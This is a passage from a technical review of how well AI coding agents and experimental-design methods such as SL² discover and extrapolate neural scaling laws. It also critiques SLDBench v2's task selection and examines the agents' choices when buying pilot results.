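| MaMMUT | 74.9, 78.4, 79.4 | 74.3, 77.3, 79.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The CLIP law's predictions are all within 1.4 percentage points of the measured accuracies, but the law's R² is negative because those three accuracies are so close together. MaMMUT's accuracies vary about twice as much, so the MaMMUT law would have an R² of 0.56 if it made the same errors as the CLIP law.

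When a task has several groups, differences between the groups also add to the spread. Part of a law's R² can therefore come from getting each architecture's general level right, even if the law predicts the effect of scale poorly. A baseline that repeats the largest pilot result in each group would show how much of the score comes from this. Choshen and colleagues used a similar check for losses and found an average error of 18% when they assumed that the target model would only equal the best smaller model. Meng and colleagues compare the agents only with the reference law.

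### How the choice of tasks favours the agents

Meng and colleagues discarded the 30 scenarios on which the reference law scored above 0.8, so its median over all 60 eligible scenarios would be around 0.8. That is higher than any agent's median on the 30 that remain. The agents would probably do well on the discarded scenarios too, since they could fit the same power law. But the gap of almost 0.3 applies only to scenarios selected because the reference law did poorly on them.

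This kind of selection can create a gap between two equally good methods. Suppose method A has an R² of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 on four tasks, and method B has 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6. Both average 0.75. If we keep only the tasks on which A scored 0.8 or less, A averages 0.6 and B still averages 0.75. Some of the reference law's failures may likewise be due to chance, especially on tasks with only 13 or 15 target results.

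Phang, Chen and colleagues found the same problem in tests of language understanding (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021). They used each of 18 models in turn as a filter, removing the questions that were easy for it and testing all 18 on the rest. Stronger filters generally lowered all the models' scores, but a model did especially badly on questions it had helped to select. The ranking of the models also changed with the filter. In SLDBench v2 the reference law is the filter, so its score is lowered most. The comparison among the eight agents is less exposed to this problem, because no agent's score influenced the selection.

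The 30 tasks are also less varied than one might expect from their number. Twelve come from ColPret, a collection of results assembled by Choshen and colleagues, and five come from the experiments of Nezhurina and colleagues. Five of the ColPret tasks concern OPT, a family of language models from Meta. Each has 114 pilot results and 33 target results, apparently because all five use scores of the same models on different sets of questions. A functional form that suits one of these tasks may well suit the other four.

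When Meng and colleagues compare the passive and active settings, they account for the uneven number of tasks per source by taking a median within each source before combining the sources. The medians in the results table instead weight every task equally, and 40% of those tasks come from a single source.

### Do the agents beat experts?

None of the 30 tasks includes an expert's law as a baseline, and there is no obvious one to use for the 12 ColPret tasks. Choshen and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 laws to their collection, but those laws predict losses, while the tasks concern downstream scores.

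Experts had already published laws for some of the other data, often more refined than the reference law. The translation task uses data that Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) analysed in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. They fitted four laws to the results of five translation models trained on up to 256 million sentence pairs, then used them to predict the loss at 512 million pairs. Here x is the amount of data, ε is the loss, ε₀ is the loss from random guessing and ε∞ is the floor. The other symbols are fitted constants.

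| Law | Approximate error for the five models |
|---|---|
| ε = βx^c | 17% to 26% |
| ε = ε∞ + βx^c | 1.3% to 5.6% |
| ε = β(1/x + γ)^(−c) | 1.6% to 8.9% |
| (ε − ε∞) / (ε₀ − ε)^α = βx^c | 1.0% to 3.0% |

People devised all four laws, so a claim that an agent beat "the human law" means little unless it specifies which one. The second has nearly the same form as the reference law with a single feature. The fourth, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues published in 2022, had a lower error than the second for all five models. An agent's law could therefore be more accurate than the reference law on data like these and still be less accurate than the fourth law.

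The extra term in their law describes models that do little better than guessing and whose performance does not yet follow a power law. Nezhurina and colleagues added a constant to their law for the same reason. Many SLDBench v2 tasks involve predicting scores on question-answering tests, where small models are often close to guessing, so an expert would probably have improved on the reference law there too.

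Huang and colleagues compared agents' formulas with published ones on problems from six scientific disciplines. A formula scores 1 if it predicts new data perfectly, 0.5 if it is as accurate as the strongest published formula, and 0 if its error is at least twice that formula's. GPT-6 averaged 0.513 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.501, while the other 12 models averaged below 0.5.

The four models tested in both benchmarks all easily beat the reference law in SLDBench v2. Against the published formulas, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.489, Kimi K3 0.474, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.440 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.401. The conditions differed, since Huang and colleagues limited each agent to 30 turns and medium reasoning. They also chose the strongest published formula by its accuracy on the test data, which gives the human formulas the same advantage as a best-of-three score. Even so, the results show that a model can do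 much better than a standard fit without surpassing the best human formula.

When all the data are supplied, current coding agents usually find a better law than a fixed power-law program on problems where that program does poorly. It is not yet known whether they also beat specialists in scaling laws. For the translation task and the five image-model tasks, someone could find out without any new training by refitting the published laws to the same pilot results and scoring them on the same target runs.

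## How should the next experiment be chosen?

The agents in those tests received every pilot result for free, but a developer has to pay for each pilot run and decide which ones are worth the price. Choosing the runs well is a mathematical problem that doesn't require a language model. Suppose the developer has already chosen a functional form, knows the price of every possible run, and wants to accurately predict the result of a much larger target run.

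### Two laws that agree on the cheap runs

Suppose the scaling law has the form E + A/x^α, where x is a run's compute as a multiple of the smallest run's. The pilot runs at x = 1 and x = 4 ended with losses of 3.00 and 2.50, and the target run has x = 1,024. Two very different laws fit these results, a high-floor law, 2 + x^(−0.5), and a low-floor law, 1 + 2x^(−0.2075).

| Compute x (also the price) | High-floor law | Low-floor law | Difference | 1,000 × difference² / price |
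|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 2.73 | 0.025 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 2.13 | 1.84 | 0.28 | 1.24 |
| 256 | 2.06 | 1.63 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 1,024 | 2.03 | 1.47 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

More runs at x = 1 or x = 4 cannot distinguish the two laws, because both predict the same loss there. Between those points, the laws differ by at most about 0.025. If repeated runs scatter with a standard deviation of 0.02, one run at x = 16 separates the laws by about six standard deviations. To separate them as clearly at x = 2, the developer would have to average 25 runs, using 50 units of compute instead of 16. Averaging also would not remove systematic error. An error of 1% in the small runs, perhaps from a slightly unsuitable learning rate, would be as large as the difference between the laws.

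The last column measures how well a run distinguishes the laws per unit of compute. It uses the squared difference between their predictions because the number of repeats needed to tell two predictions apart is inversely proportional to that square. The highest value in the table is at x = 64, where a run takes about 6% of the compute of the target run. The laws' predictions differ most at the target itself, but a run there takes so much compute that its value is no higher than at x = 2.

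Other laws also fit the pilot data, since for any floor below 2.5, some law passes through both results. A law with a floor of 1.9 is only 0.02 below the high-floor law at x = 16 but 0.08 below it at x = 1,024. So even after a run at x = 16 has ruled out the low-floor law, a run at x = 64 may still be worthwhile. Mlodozeniec and Frei found a similar pattern with a synthetic dataset, where the constants of the near-optimal fits formed a long, curved region.

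A small run can be informative. Many developers train all their pilot models on the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. If the exponents α and β in the 2022 formula are equal, its two penalties combine into a single term, (A + B/20^α)/N^α, and developers can estimate only the sum in brackets from the pilot runs, not A and B separately. With both exponents at 0.3, for example, A = 400 and B = 400 give the same predictions as A = 200 and B = 891 for models of any size with 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 100 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, the two laws' predicted losses differ by 0.55. Training that model would take half the compute of a 1-billion-parameter pilot run at the usual ratio.

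Real exponents are close but not equal, so the penalties are hard, but not impossible, to separate. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) derived a test that developers can use before training anything to check whether their planned ratios vary enough. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed the test, including three that used a single ratio. The team also trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, designs without fixed ratios predicted held-out runs better than a design with twelve fixed ratios.

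### D-optimal and V-optimal design

Statisticians call this problem optimal experimental design, and Kirstine Smith worked out optimal designs for fitting polynomials in 1918. The main quantity is sensitivity, which is how much a run's predicted loss changes when one constant changes slightly. A run is informative about the constants to which its loss is sensitive. One can use the sensitivities of all the runs and the size of the noise to calculate which combinations of constants remain plausible after the fit. With two constants, these combinations form roughly an ellipse.

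D-optimal design chooses the run that most shrinks the volume of this plausible region. It favors estimating all the constants well, whether or not they matter for the target. V-optimal design chooses the run that most reduces the variance of the predictions at specified points, such as the target runs. Suppose the target model will train on so much data that the data penalty B/D^β almost vanishes. A D-optimal design still uses part of the budget to estimate B and β, while a V-optimal design does so only if errors in them would distort the estimates of the other constants.

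Predictions at the target are more accurate when the runs cover a wide range of scales. If a developer draws a power law without a floor, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, through runs at x = 1 and x = 4, the error at x = 1,024 is typically 6.4 times the noise in a single run. With runs at x = 1 and x = 16, it is 2.9 times. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (Chen, Ament and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in grid searches for the best learning rate. Spreading the runs evenly over all scales gave a better law than concentrating them on small models, even though it measured the optimum at each scale less precisely.

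When a law has unknown exponents, the best set of runs depends on the values being estimated, whereas for a straight line it is the same whatever the slope. In the form E + A/x^α, the sensitivity of the prediction to A is x^(−α). At x = 1,024 this is 0.03 under the high-floor law and 0.24 under the low-floor law. The developer therefore needs an estimate of the law to choose the runs that will improve that estimate. The usual solution is to choose one run at a time and refit after each result. But if the current best fit is the wrong law, the developer may choose the wrong run, because the sensitivities are calculated from that fit.

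### How SL² chooses a run

Li and colleagues designed SL² (short for "Scaling Laws, Spend Less") to take several plausible fits into account. The user supplies a functional form, a pool of possible runs with their prices, and the features of the target runs. SL² first performs the cheapest runs in the pool, 2.5 for each constant in the functional form, to get the initial fit that its calculations require.

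SL² then fits the law from 64 starting points, which often lead to different solutions. It groups the solutions by their predictions for the target runs, since very different constants can give almost the same extrapolation. From each group it keeps the solution with the lowest fitting error, called a basin after the valley in the error surface where the search ended.

Each basin gets a weight proportional to its mean squared error raised to the power −n/(2T), where n is the number of results so far and T controls how strongly the weights favour the best fit. With T = 1 and 20 results, a basin with a 10% higher error than the best one gets about 39% of its weight. As results accumulate, the same difference in error reduces a basin's weight further.

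SL² then measures the uncertainty about the target. For a single target run, it is

V = Σ w_k v_k + Σ w_k (f_k − f̄)²

Here w_k is the weight of basin k, f_k is its prediction, and f̄ is the weighted average of the predictions. The variance v_k measures how much that basin's prediction could change if the constants changed slightly within the basin. The first sum is the uncertainty within basins, and the second is how much the predictions differ between basins. When there are several target runs, SL² averages V over them.

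Suppose the high-floor and low-floor laws were two basins with equal weights, and each law's prediction had a standard deviation of 0.1 at x = 1,024. The uncertainty within basins would be 0.01. The predictions of 2.03 and 1.47 are each 0.28 from their average, so the disagreement between basins would be 0.077. Almost 90% of the total uncertainty would be about which of the two laws is right.

For every run that still fits in its budget, SL² calculates how much V would fall, averaged over the results that the basins predict. A run at x = 4 would leave the weights of the two laws roughly equal whatever its result, while a run at x = 16 would move almost all the weight to one law and nearly eliminate the disagreement between basins.

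Within a basin, the candidate run is expected to remove a share ρ² of the variance v_k, where ρ is the correlation between the run's result and the target's loss, given what the basin leaves uncertain. A run with a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, and one with a correlation of 0.3 removes 9%. Noise in the result lowers the correlation, so a very noisy run scores poorly.

Finally, SL² divides the total expected reduction by the run's price raised to the power 0.4. A run that costs 100 times as much as another therefore needs 6.3 times the expected reduction to get the same score. SL² carries out the highest-scoring run that fits the remaining budget, adds the result to its data and refits the law. It repeats this until the budget runs out.

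The exponent 0.4 is a compromise between 0, which ignores how much compute a run uses, and 1, which scores runs by the uncertainty they remove per unit of compute. With a small budget, SL² had an average R² of −0.35 at an exponent of 0 and 0.27 at 0.4. An exponent of 1 led SL² to choose too many runs that used little compute, and its average R² at the largest budget was 0.68, compared with 0.79 at 0.4. An exponent of 0.25 did slightly better than 0.4 at every budget, so the reported results do not depend on a finely tuned value.

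### How well it worked

Li and colleagues tested SL² on eight scaling problems whose training runs were already finished, so choosing a run only revealed its recorded result. Six problems had ten functional forms each, one had four and one had a single form, which made 65 combinations of problem and form. The pools contained between 36 and 2,702 runs. Li and colleagues repeated each test ten times and again counted any R² below −1 as −1.

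SL² was compared with five other ways of choosing runs, all using the same fitting procedure. The D-optimal and V-optimal methods started with the same cheap runs as SL² and divided their scores by the same power of the cost, but they calculated sensitivities from the best current fit alone. The budgets were 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole pool's cost for six problems, and 20%, 35% and 50% for data mixing and sparsity, where costs vary less. The table averages the published R² scores on the target runs over the eight problems.

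| Method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheapest run | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Random, favouring cheap runs | −0.32 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| D-optimal | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| V-optimal | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Methods that use sensitivities did far better than choosing experiments by price alone or at random. Most of the remaining improvement came from V-optimal design's focus on the target runs. SL² scored best or tied for best on all eight problems at the largest budget, but its average lead over V-optimal design was never more than about 0.04. A developer who finds basins too complicated would lose little by using V-optimal design instead.

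The results for SL² varied widely between problems:

| Problem | Budgets | R² at each budget | R² with the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | 1%, 5%, 10% | 0.96, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Limited unique data | 1%, 5%, 10% | 0.73, 0.85, 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Farseer | 1%, 5%, 10% | 0.60, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Mixture of experts | 1%, 5%, 10% | 0.59, 0.65, 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Learning rate and batch size | 1%, 5%, 10% | −0.66, 0.00, 0.22 | 0.04 |
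| Parallel processing of one input | 1%, 5%, 10% | −1.00, 0.77, 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Data mixing | 20%, 35%, 50% | 0.64, 0.89, 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Sparsity | 20%, 35%, 50% | 0.31, 0.44, 0.53 | 0.37 |

One percent of the budget was enough on the vocabulary problem, but every method scored −1 with that budget on the parallel problem. That score is little evidence of how well the methods choose experiments, because the pool has only 36 runs and the starting runs alone would use 1.6% of the total.

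The learning-rate and batch-size problem was the hardest. At the largest budget, SL² scored only 0.22, V-optimal design scored 0.18, and choosing the runs that needed the least compute scored −0.80. The standard deviation of SL²'s score was 0.55 across forms and repeats, so the choice of form mattered much more than the choice between SL² and V-optimal design. With one of the ten forms, SL² averaged 0.71 using at most 5% of the compute needed to run the whole pool, compared with 0.57 for V-optimal design and 0.16 for D-optimal design.

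In one example from this problem, though, SL² found a nearly optimal learning rate and batch size for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, using only 1% of the budget needed to run every experiment in the pool. A law can correctly predict which settings give the lowest loss and still be wrong about the loss at other settings.

Li and colleagues tested which part of the score mattered by removing each source of uncertainty in turn. Removing the uncertainty within basins usually did more harm. On the problem with limited unique data, it lowered R² at the smallest budget from 0.73 to −0.01. Removing the disagreement between basins usually had a small effect, although it lowered R² from 0.31 to 0.08 on the sparsity problem. This fits the score's narrow lead over V-optimal design, which considers only the uncertainty within a single basin. It also fits the picture of plausible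 constants as one long region. A continuous series of laws connects the distant high-floor and low-floor laws, so much of the ambiguity can appear as uncertainty within one basin.

### Why a few runs can beat the whole pool

With its largest budget, SL² matched or beat a fit to the entire pool on every problem. Its average R² was 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the fit to the whole pool. Extra results should help on average if the functional form is correct and the fitting is perfect. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to misspecification.

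For example, suppose the high-floor law is true, but the developer assumes a pure power law with no floor. A straight line on logarithmic axes, fitted to noiseless runs at x = 1, 4, 16 and 64, predicts a loss of 1.64 at x = 1,024, where the true loss is 2.03. Fitting only the runs at x = 16 and 64 gives a closer prediction, 1.90, because the wrong form has to match only the part of the curve nearest the target. Adding nine more runs at x = 1 to the original four would worsen the prediction to 1.59.

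Choosing runs with SL² worked better than simply discarding the cheap ones. Fits to the runs that SL² chose had an average R² of 0.79, compared with 0.61 for fits to the more expensive half of each pool and 0.32 for fits to the cheaper half. SL² beat the more expensive half on six of the eight problems, usually at a much lower cost. On the vocabulary and mixture-of-experts problems, fits to the more expensive half were worse than fits to the cheaper half. Dropping the cheap runs also narrows the range of the data, which makes the constants harder to determine.

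Besides misspecification, a poor numerical search may have made the fit to the whole pool worse. For the learning-rate form on which SL² averaged 0.71, the fit to the whole pool averaged −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.66 across repeats. The data were the same each time, so the search must have ended at different solutions. A better search might therefore have removed part of SL²'s advantage.

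### When the assumed form is wrong

SL² calculates the value of each run as if the functional form were correct and does not detect when it is wrong, so its success with imperfect forms is partly luck. Researchers have known about this problem for decades. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* notes that all three of its criteria for choosing data assume a correct set of hypotheses, which "may prove to be their main weakness". *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) explains that choosing data adaptively can amplify a misspecified model's errors, because the chosen data do not represent the range over which the model has to predict.

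The optimal design for a law with three constants often uses only three distinct scales, so the law can fit perfectly even if its form is wrong. A developer who doubts the form should include at least one run at another scale, even if that run has a low score.

Li and colleagues warn that SL² is less reliable when performance changes abruptly at a scale beyond the pilot runs and the functional form does not allow for such a change. No choice of pilot runs could solve this, because none would show any sign of the change. Their tests also provide little evidence about severe misspecification, since the researchers excluded a problem with U-shaped scaling that the available forms fitted poorly even with all the data.

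Another weakness is that SL² plans only one run ahead. Two runs may be valuable together although neither is worth doing alone. For example, the first run of a new architecture shows its level of performance but not how fast it improves with scale, so a one-step score can undervalue that run. SL² may also spend its budget on several medium-sized runs and then have too little left for a large one. And because it waits for each result before choosing again, it would make poor use of a cluster that can train many models at once. For future work, Li and colleagues suggest planning several steps ahead and choosing runs in batches.

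### Tests beyond SL²

Chen and colleagues point out that SL² was tested only on recorded results. Their method, Power-Law Entropy Search, was also tested on new training runs. It looks for a law of the form c N^α D^β that gives the best learning rate for model size N and amount of data D. It uses the runs so far to estimate how loss depends on learning rate and scale, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then chooses the run that is expected to shrink the plausible region for c, α and β the most relative to the compute used. This selection rule is close to D-optimal design.

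The new runs used language models with 9.4 to 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Over ten repeats, the method reached the best achievable loss at the held-out scale with less than a tenth of the compute that grid search and two other methods needed. This shows that choosing runs adaptively can save compute in real training, at least for small models. But D was always 20N, so the runs varied only one dimension of scale and can determine only the sum of α and β, not each exponent.

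Jha and colleagues fit laws for the best achievable loss, which require runs with good learning rates and batch sizes even though neither appears in the formula. Their method first searches for good settings using runs that need little compute, then gradually allows runs that need more. It also uses a statistical model to estimate the results of runs that have not been done. With 1% of the compute of a full grid, its predictions at 10^25 to 10^29 FLOPs differed from those of a law fitted to the full grid by 1.1% to 1.6% on average. The standard deviations were larger than these averages, so a single attempt could be much further off. The comparison is also with another fitted law, not with real runs at that scale, so both laws can be wrong in the same way if the functional form is wrong.

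The same caution applies to deciding when to stop. Chen and colleagues suggest ending the search once the uncertainty at the target scale is small. In one of their simulations, it was small enough after six rounds, and further runs hardly changed the law. But the uncertainty calculation assumes that the form is correct. SL² and Power-Law Entropy Search start from a given form, whereas the agents that Meng and colleagues tested in the active setting have to find the form while collecting data.

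## How well do agents choose their own experiments?

Agents predict much less accurately when they have to choose their own pilot results than when they receive all of them. Meng and colleagues tested the same eight systems on the same 30 tasks in both settings, with the same hidden target runs.

### Buying from a price list

In the active setting, the agent starts with a list of every result in the pool. Each row gives the result's features, group and charge (usually the compute that the training run took), but not its outcome. The agent requests results in batches, and a tool reveals the recorded outcomes and adds the charges to a log. Between batches, the agent can fit laws and decide what to request next. It has one hour per task. No training takes place, so even when an agent requests 10^20 FLOPs of experiments, the only real expense is running the language model.

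The agent has no budget limit. The instructions tell it that its spending will appear next to its accuracy, but only R² counts toward the score. An agent that aimed only for a high R² could buy the whole pool, which would put it back in the passive setting. The results therefore depend on how much each system decided to spend, as well as on how well it chose its experiments.

### What the eight systems achieved

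Each system again attempted every task three times. In the table, a failed run is one with an R² of 0 or less, or no valid score.

| System | Median R² | Change from passive | Failed runs (%) | Runs above 0.5 (%) | Median cost share (%) | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.570 | −0.181 | 22.2 | 55.6 | 4.01 | 0.688 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.555 | −0.187 | 33.3 | 45.6 | 17.75 | 0.692 |
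| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.540 | −0.188 | 21.1 | 51.1 | 21.51 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.514 | −0.214 | 28.9 | 51.1 | 35.20 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.398 | −0.348 | 34.4 | 42.2 | 5.35 | 0.667 |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.350 | −0.387 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 3.44 | 0.566 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.255 | −0.499 | 37.8 | 42.2 | 7.78 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.235 | −0.488 | 35.6 | 41.1 | 17.59 | 0.576 |

In the active setting, the medians range from 0.235 to 0.570, compared with 0.723 to 0.753 in the passive setting. Meng and colleagues also found that the normalised error of an active run was typically 1.5 to 4.7 times that of the matching passive run, depending on the system.

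Much of the decline comes from failed runs. Across all systems, the share of runs that failed rose from 11.4% to 31.7%, while nearly half still scored above 0.5. A developer who runs an agent once in the active setting therefore has almost a one in three chance of getting a law that predicts the target runs no better than their average does.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest median R², with a median cost share of 4.01%. The reference law, the fixed power law from the passive tests, had a median R² of 0.455 when fitted to the entire pool. Claude Opus 5.5 and three other systems beat that figure with part of the data.

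Passive results don't reliably predict which agents will do well when they choose their own experiments. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest passive median but the second-lowest active median. The rank correlation between the two sets of medians was 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order. A weak correlation is unsurprising because the passive medians were too close together to rank the systems reliably.

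Among the eight systems, those that spent less generally had a larger increase in failures, but there are clear exceptions. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had almost the same median cost share, yet their median R² differed by 0.32. DeepSeek V4 Flash spent less than 1% of the pool's cost in 22.2% of its runs and more than 90% in 27.8%.

### Were the data at fault?

Buying results in stages might itself make the task harder, since it takes up part of the hour and the evidence arrives in pieces. Meng and colleagues tested this on the 67 active runs in which the agent bought the whole pool and so ended up with the same data as in the passive setting. The active run's R² was higher by more than 0.01 in 38.8% of these cases, the passive run's was higher in 29.9%, and the two were about equal in the rest. The loss in the other runs must therefore come mainly from the agents' choice of which results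 to buy.

More than half of the 67 runs came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two systems with the lowest active medians. Even these systems had no trouble with the interface when they bought the whole pool. But the agents decided when to buy the whole pool, and they may have done so on unusual tasks.

A test in another field also suggests that the choice of experiments matters. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find which variables directly affect an outcome in a simulated system. The agent can buy observations made without intervening, or experiments in which it sets some of the variables. To find a direct effect by experiment, it should change one variable and hold the others fixed, because otherwise a variable that affects the outcome only through another one can look like a direct cause.

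In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ready-made experiments for 15 such systems. It found exactly the right causes in 14 of them when the experiments held the other variables fixed, but in only 9 when the experiments let those variables respond. Liu and colleagues analyzed 3,802 attempts by 13 models on systems with linear effects. Of the errors whose source they could identify, they traced 94.4% to the design of the experiments.

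That percentage probably overstates the case, because many of the attempts could have succeeded with better analysis. In 80% of the checkable linear attempts, the agent had enough plain observations to work out the direct causes but never did the necessary calculation. Giving an agent four basic statistical tools helped more than giving it 125 times the budget. The same may be true of scaling laws, where an agent with a better formula or fitting method needs less data.

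### A preference for cheap results

All eight systems in the scaling-law tests favoured cheap results. Hy4-Preview typically bought about 40% of the results in the pool for 3.44% of the total cost. The agents usually began in the cheaper half of each group's price range and moved up in later batches. Starting this way is reasonable because cheap results can reveal which variables matter before the agent pays for large runs, but stopping too early is a problem.

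In 10.7% of the active runs, the agent selected no experiments from at least one group. In another 16.7%, it selected from every group but lost some of the independent variation in the pool. For example, an agent might select only training runs with the same number of tokens per parameter, even if the pool contains others that would help separate the effects of model size and data.

Gaps like these do not fully explain the results, because Claude Opus 5.5 left almost as many as Hy4-Preview. Either a group or some independent variation was missing in 46.7% of its runs, compared with 47.8% for Hy4-Preview. The two systems also spent about the same share of the pool's cost, but they spent it differently:

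| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Hy4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost share | 4.01% | 3.44% |
| Share of results bought | 21.5% | 40.4% |
| Price position of first batch | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Price position of last batch | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Median R² | 0.570 | 0.350 |

The price position is 0 for the cheapest result in a group and 1 for the most expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 bought about half as many results but finished with more expensive ones, which come from larger runs and are closer to the targets. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that the buying pattern caused the gap. That explanation is consistent with the results described below, where simple programs did the buying.

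### Two failures

One of the worst failures is the image-segmentation run by DeepSeek V4 Pro described earlier, in which a shared exponent of 0.05 led to an R² of −10.8. The price list had 173 results, and the most expensive cost about 15,000 times as much as the cheapest. The agent bought 78 of them for 4.4% of the total cost. In the four groups where it bought all eight results, the largest run used 307 million training samples. In the 14 groups where it bought only two, the runs used 1.28 and 3.07 million. The target runs used between 640 million and 3.07 billion samples, so the law had to extrapolate by a factor of up to 1,000 in those 14 groups.

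With so few samples, the forecast depends almost entirely on the exponent. The predicted improvement from 3.07 million to 3.07 billion samples is 6.5 times the improvement between the two observed results if the exponent is 0.05, but only 1.8 times if it is 0.5. A small exponent also magnifies noise. With an exponent of 0.05, an error of about 0.01 in each result typically puts the prediction at 3.07 billion samples off by 0.10, nearly three times the standard deviation of the target outcomes (about 0.036).

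The table shows the errors for some of the groups. Each group is a vision transformer, a common type of image model, trained with either the CLIP or the MaMMUT objective.

| Group | Results bought | Largest purchase (million samples) | Typical error on target runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, MaMMUT | 2 of 8 | 3.07 | 0.287 |
| ViT-B-32, MaMMUT | 2 of 8 | 3.07 | 0.283 |
| ViT-B-14, MaMMUT | 2 of 8 | 3.07 | 0.010 |
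| ViT-B-32, CLIP | 6 of 8 | 64 | 0.008 |
| ViT-S-32, MaMMUT | 8 of 8 | 307 | 0.058 |
| ViT-S-32, CLIP | 8 of 8 | 307 | 0.024 |

The third row shows that two low-compute results can be enough by luck. In one of these groups, a result at around 30 million samples would have tested the exponent, using about ten times the compute of the result at 3.07 million.

The other failure concerns small language models trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The pool has 12,012 results from 15 combinations of batch size and learning rate. In one run, Hy4-Preview chose 51 results, 30 of them with a batch size of 2. It chose none with a learning rate of 10^-4 and a batch size of 64 or 128, although both combinations were in the pool and among the target runs. Its R² was −83.3, so its typical error was about nine times the standard deviation of the target losses.

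Collecting more results does not necessarily fill such a gap. Kimi K3 collected 135 results on the same task but missed one combination and had an R² of −10.6. Another run by Hy4-Preview missed two combinations and had an R² of −2.4. These were three of the 24 runs on this task, and every missing combination had a learning rate of 10^-4. The best learning rate usually depends on the batch size, so an agent that fits a law to the other combinations has to guess how the two interact. An agent could avoid this mistake with a few lines of code that list every combination in the pool and mark those it has no results for.

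### The same agent can succeed and fail

Repeating a task often gave a very different result. Depending on the system, R² was positive in some of the three attempts and negative in others on 20% to 47% of the tasks. Even though GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest median cost share, its worst attempt had more than ten times the error of its best on a third of the tasks.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's best-of-three score was nonetheless 0.758, about the same as the 0.755 it scored when given all the data. So it could often find a sufficient set of results in one attempt out of three, but not reliably. Because scores vary this much between attempts, small differences between systems in the results table are not meaningful.

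Meng and colleagues suggest that an early batch of experiments can lead the agent to the wrong formula and influence the experiments it chooses afterwards. Agents do sometimes keep a formula after seeing evidence against it. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied failed attempts at two sets of tasks by an agent using Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small Google model. One set came from *NewtonBench*, a benchmark of 324 tasks in which agents experiment on simulated systems to discover altered laws of physics. The other concerned the speed of chemical reactions. In about a quarter of the failures on each set, the agent noticed that a result contradicted its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

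The proposed remedy, EpiCompass, keeps a record of every hypothesis with the results for and against it, updates the record after each experiment, and makes the agent review all of it before submitting a final law. It raised accuracy on *NewtonBench* by up to a relative 19.9% over the best alternative method tested. A similar record could help an agent studying scaling laws see that it has not yet tested its exponent in most of the groups.

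### Four simple buying rules

Meng and colleagues also tested four rules that choose results without looking at any outcome. They fitted the reference law to whatever each rule bought:

- Cheapest first buys results in order of price.
- Random buys them in random order.
- Cheapest in each group goes round the groups in turn and buys the next cheapest result from each.
- Price spread also goes round the groups, but buys the cheapest result, then the most expensive, then one from the middle, and so on. It skips any result that no longer fits the budget.

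The table gives the median R² over the 30 tasks.

| Budget (% of pool cost) | Cheapest first | Random | Cheapest in each group | Price spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.646 | −0.297 | −2.029 | −0.488 |
| 2 | −0.811 | −0.082 | −1.456 | −0.005 |
| 5 | −0.182 | −0.003 | −0.664 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.085 | −0.044 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.150 | −0.276 | 0.173 |
| 50 | 0.272 | 0.360 | 0.138 | 0.323 |
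| 100 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Buying only the cheapest results in each group was the worst rule at every budget below 100%. The price-spread rule goes through the groups in the same order, so the large gap between the two rules comes from the range of prices within each group. Within a group, a higher price usually means a larger run, so the price-spread rule provides a wider range of scales for estimating the law's slope. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the same mistake on the segmentation task by buying only small results in most groups.

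Price spread is not clearly the best of the four, though. Random buying did about as well, presumably because a random selection also includes some expensive results. At a budget of 10%, price spread did slightly worse than cheapest first.

Part of the benefit of expensive results may also be an artefact of the reference law. Its predictions must stay within the range of the purchased results, and one expensive result widens that range. An agent that writes its own law without this restriction might gain less from the same result.

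The four best agents were more accurate than any of these rules. With half the pool's cost to spend, no rule got above 0.36, while those agents had medians above 0.51 at median cost shares of 4% to 35%. But the agents also wrote their own laws, and the benchmark contains only tasks on which the reference law does poorly, so, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison does not show that the agents chose their data efficiently. A further experiment could test this by using the price-spread rule to buy results at the same cost as an agent's purchases, then having the same agent find a law from them.

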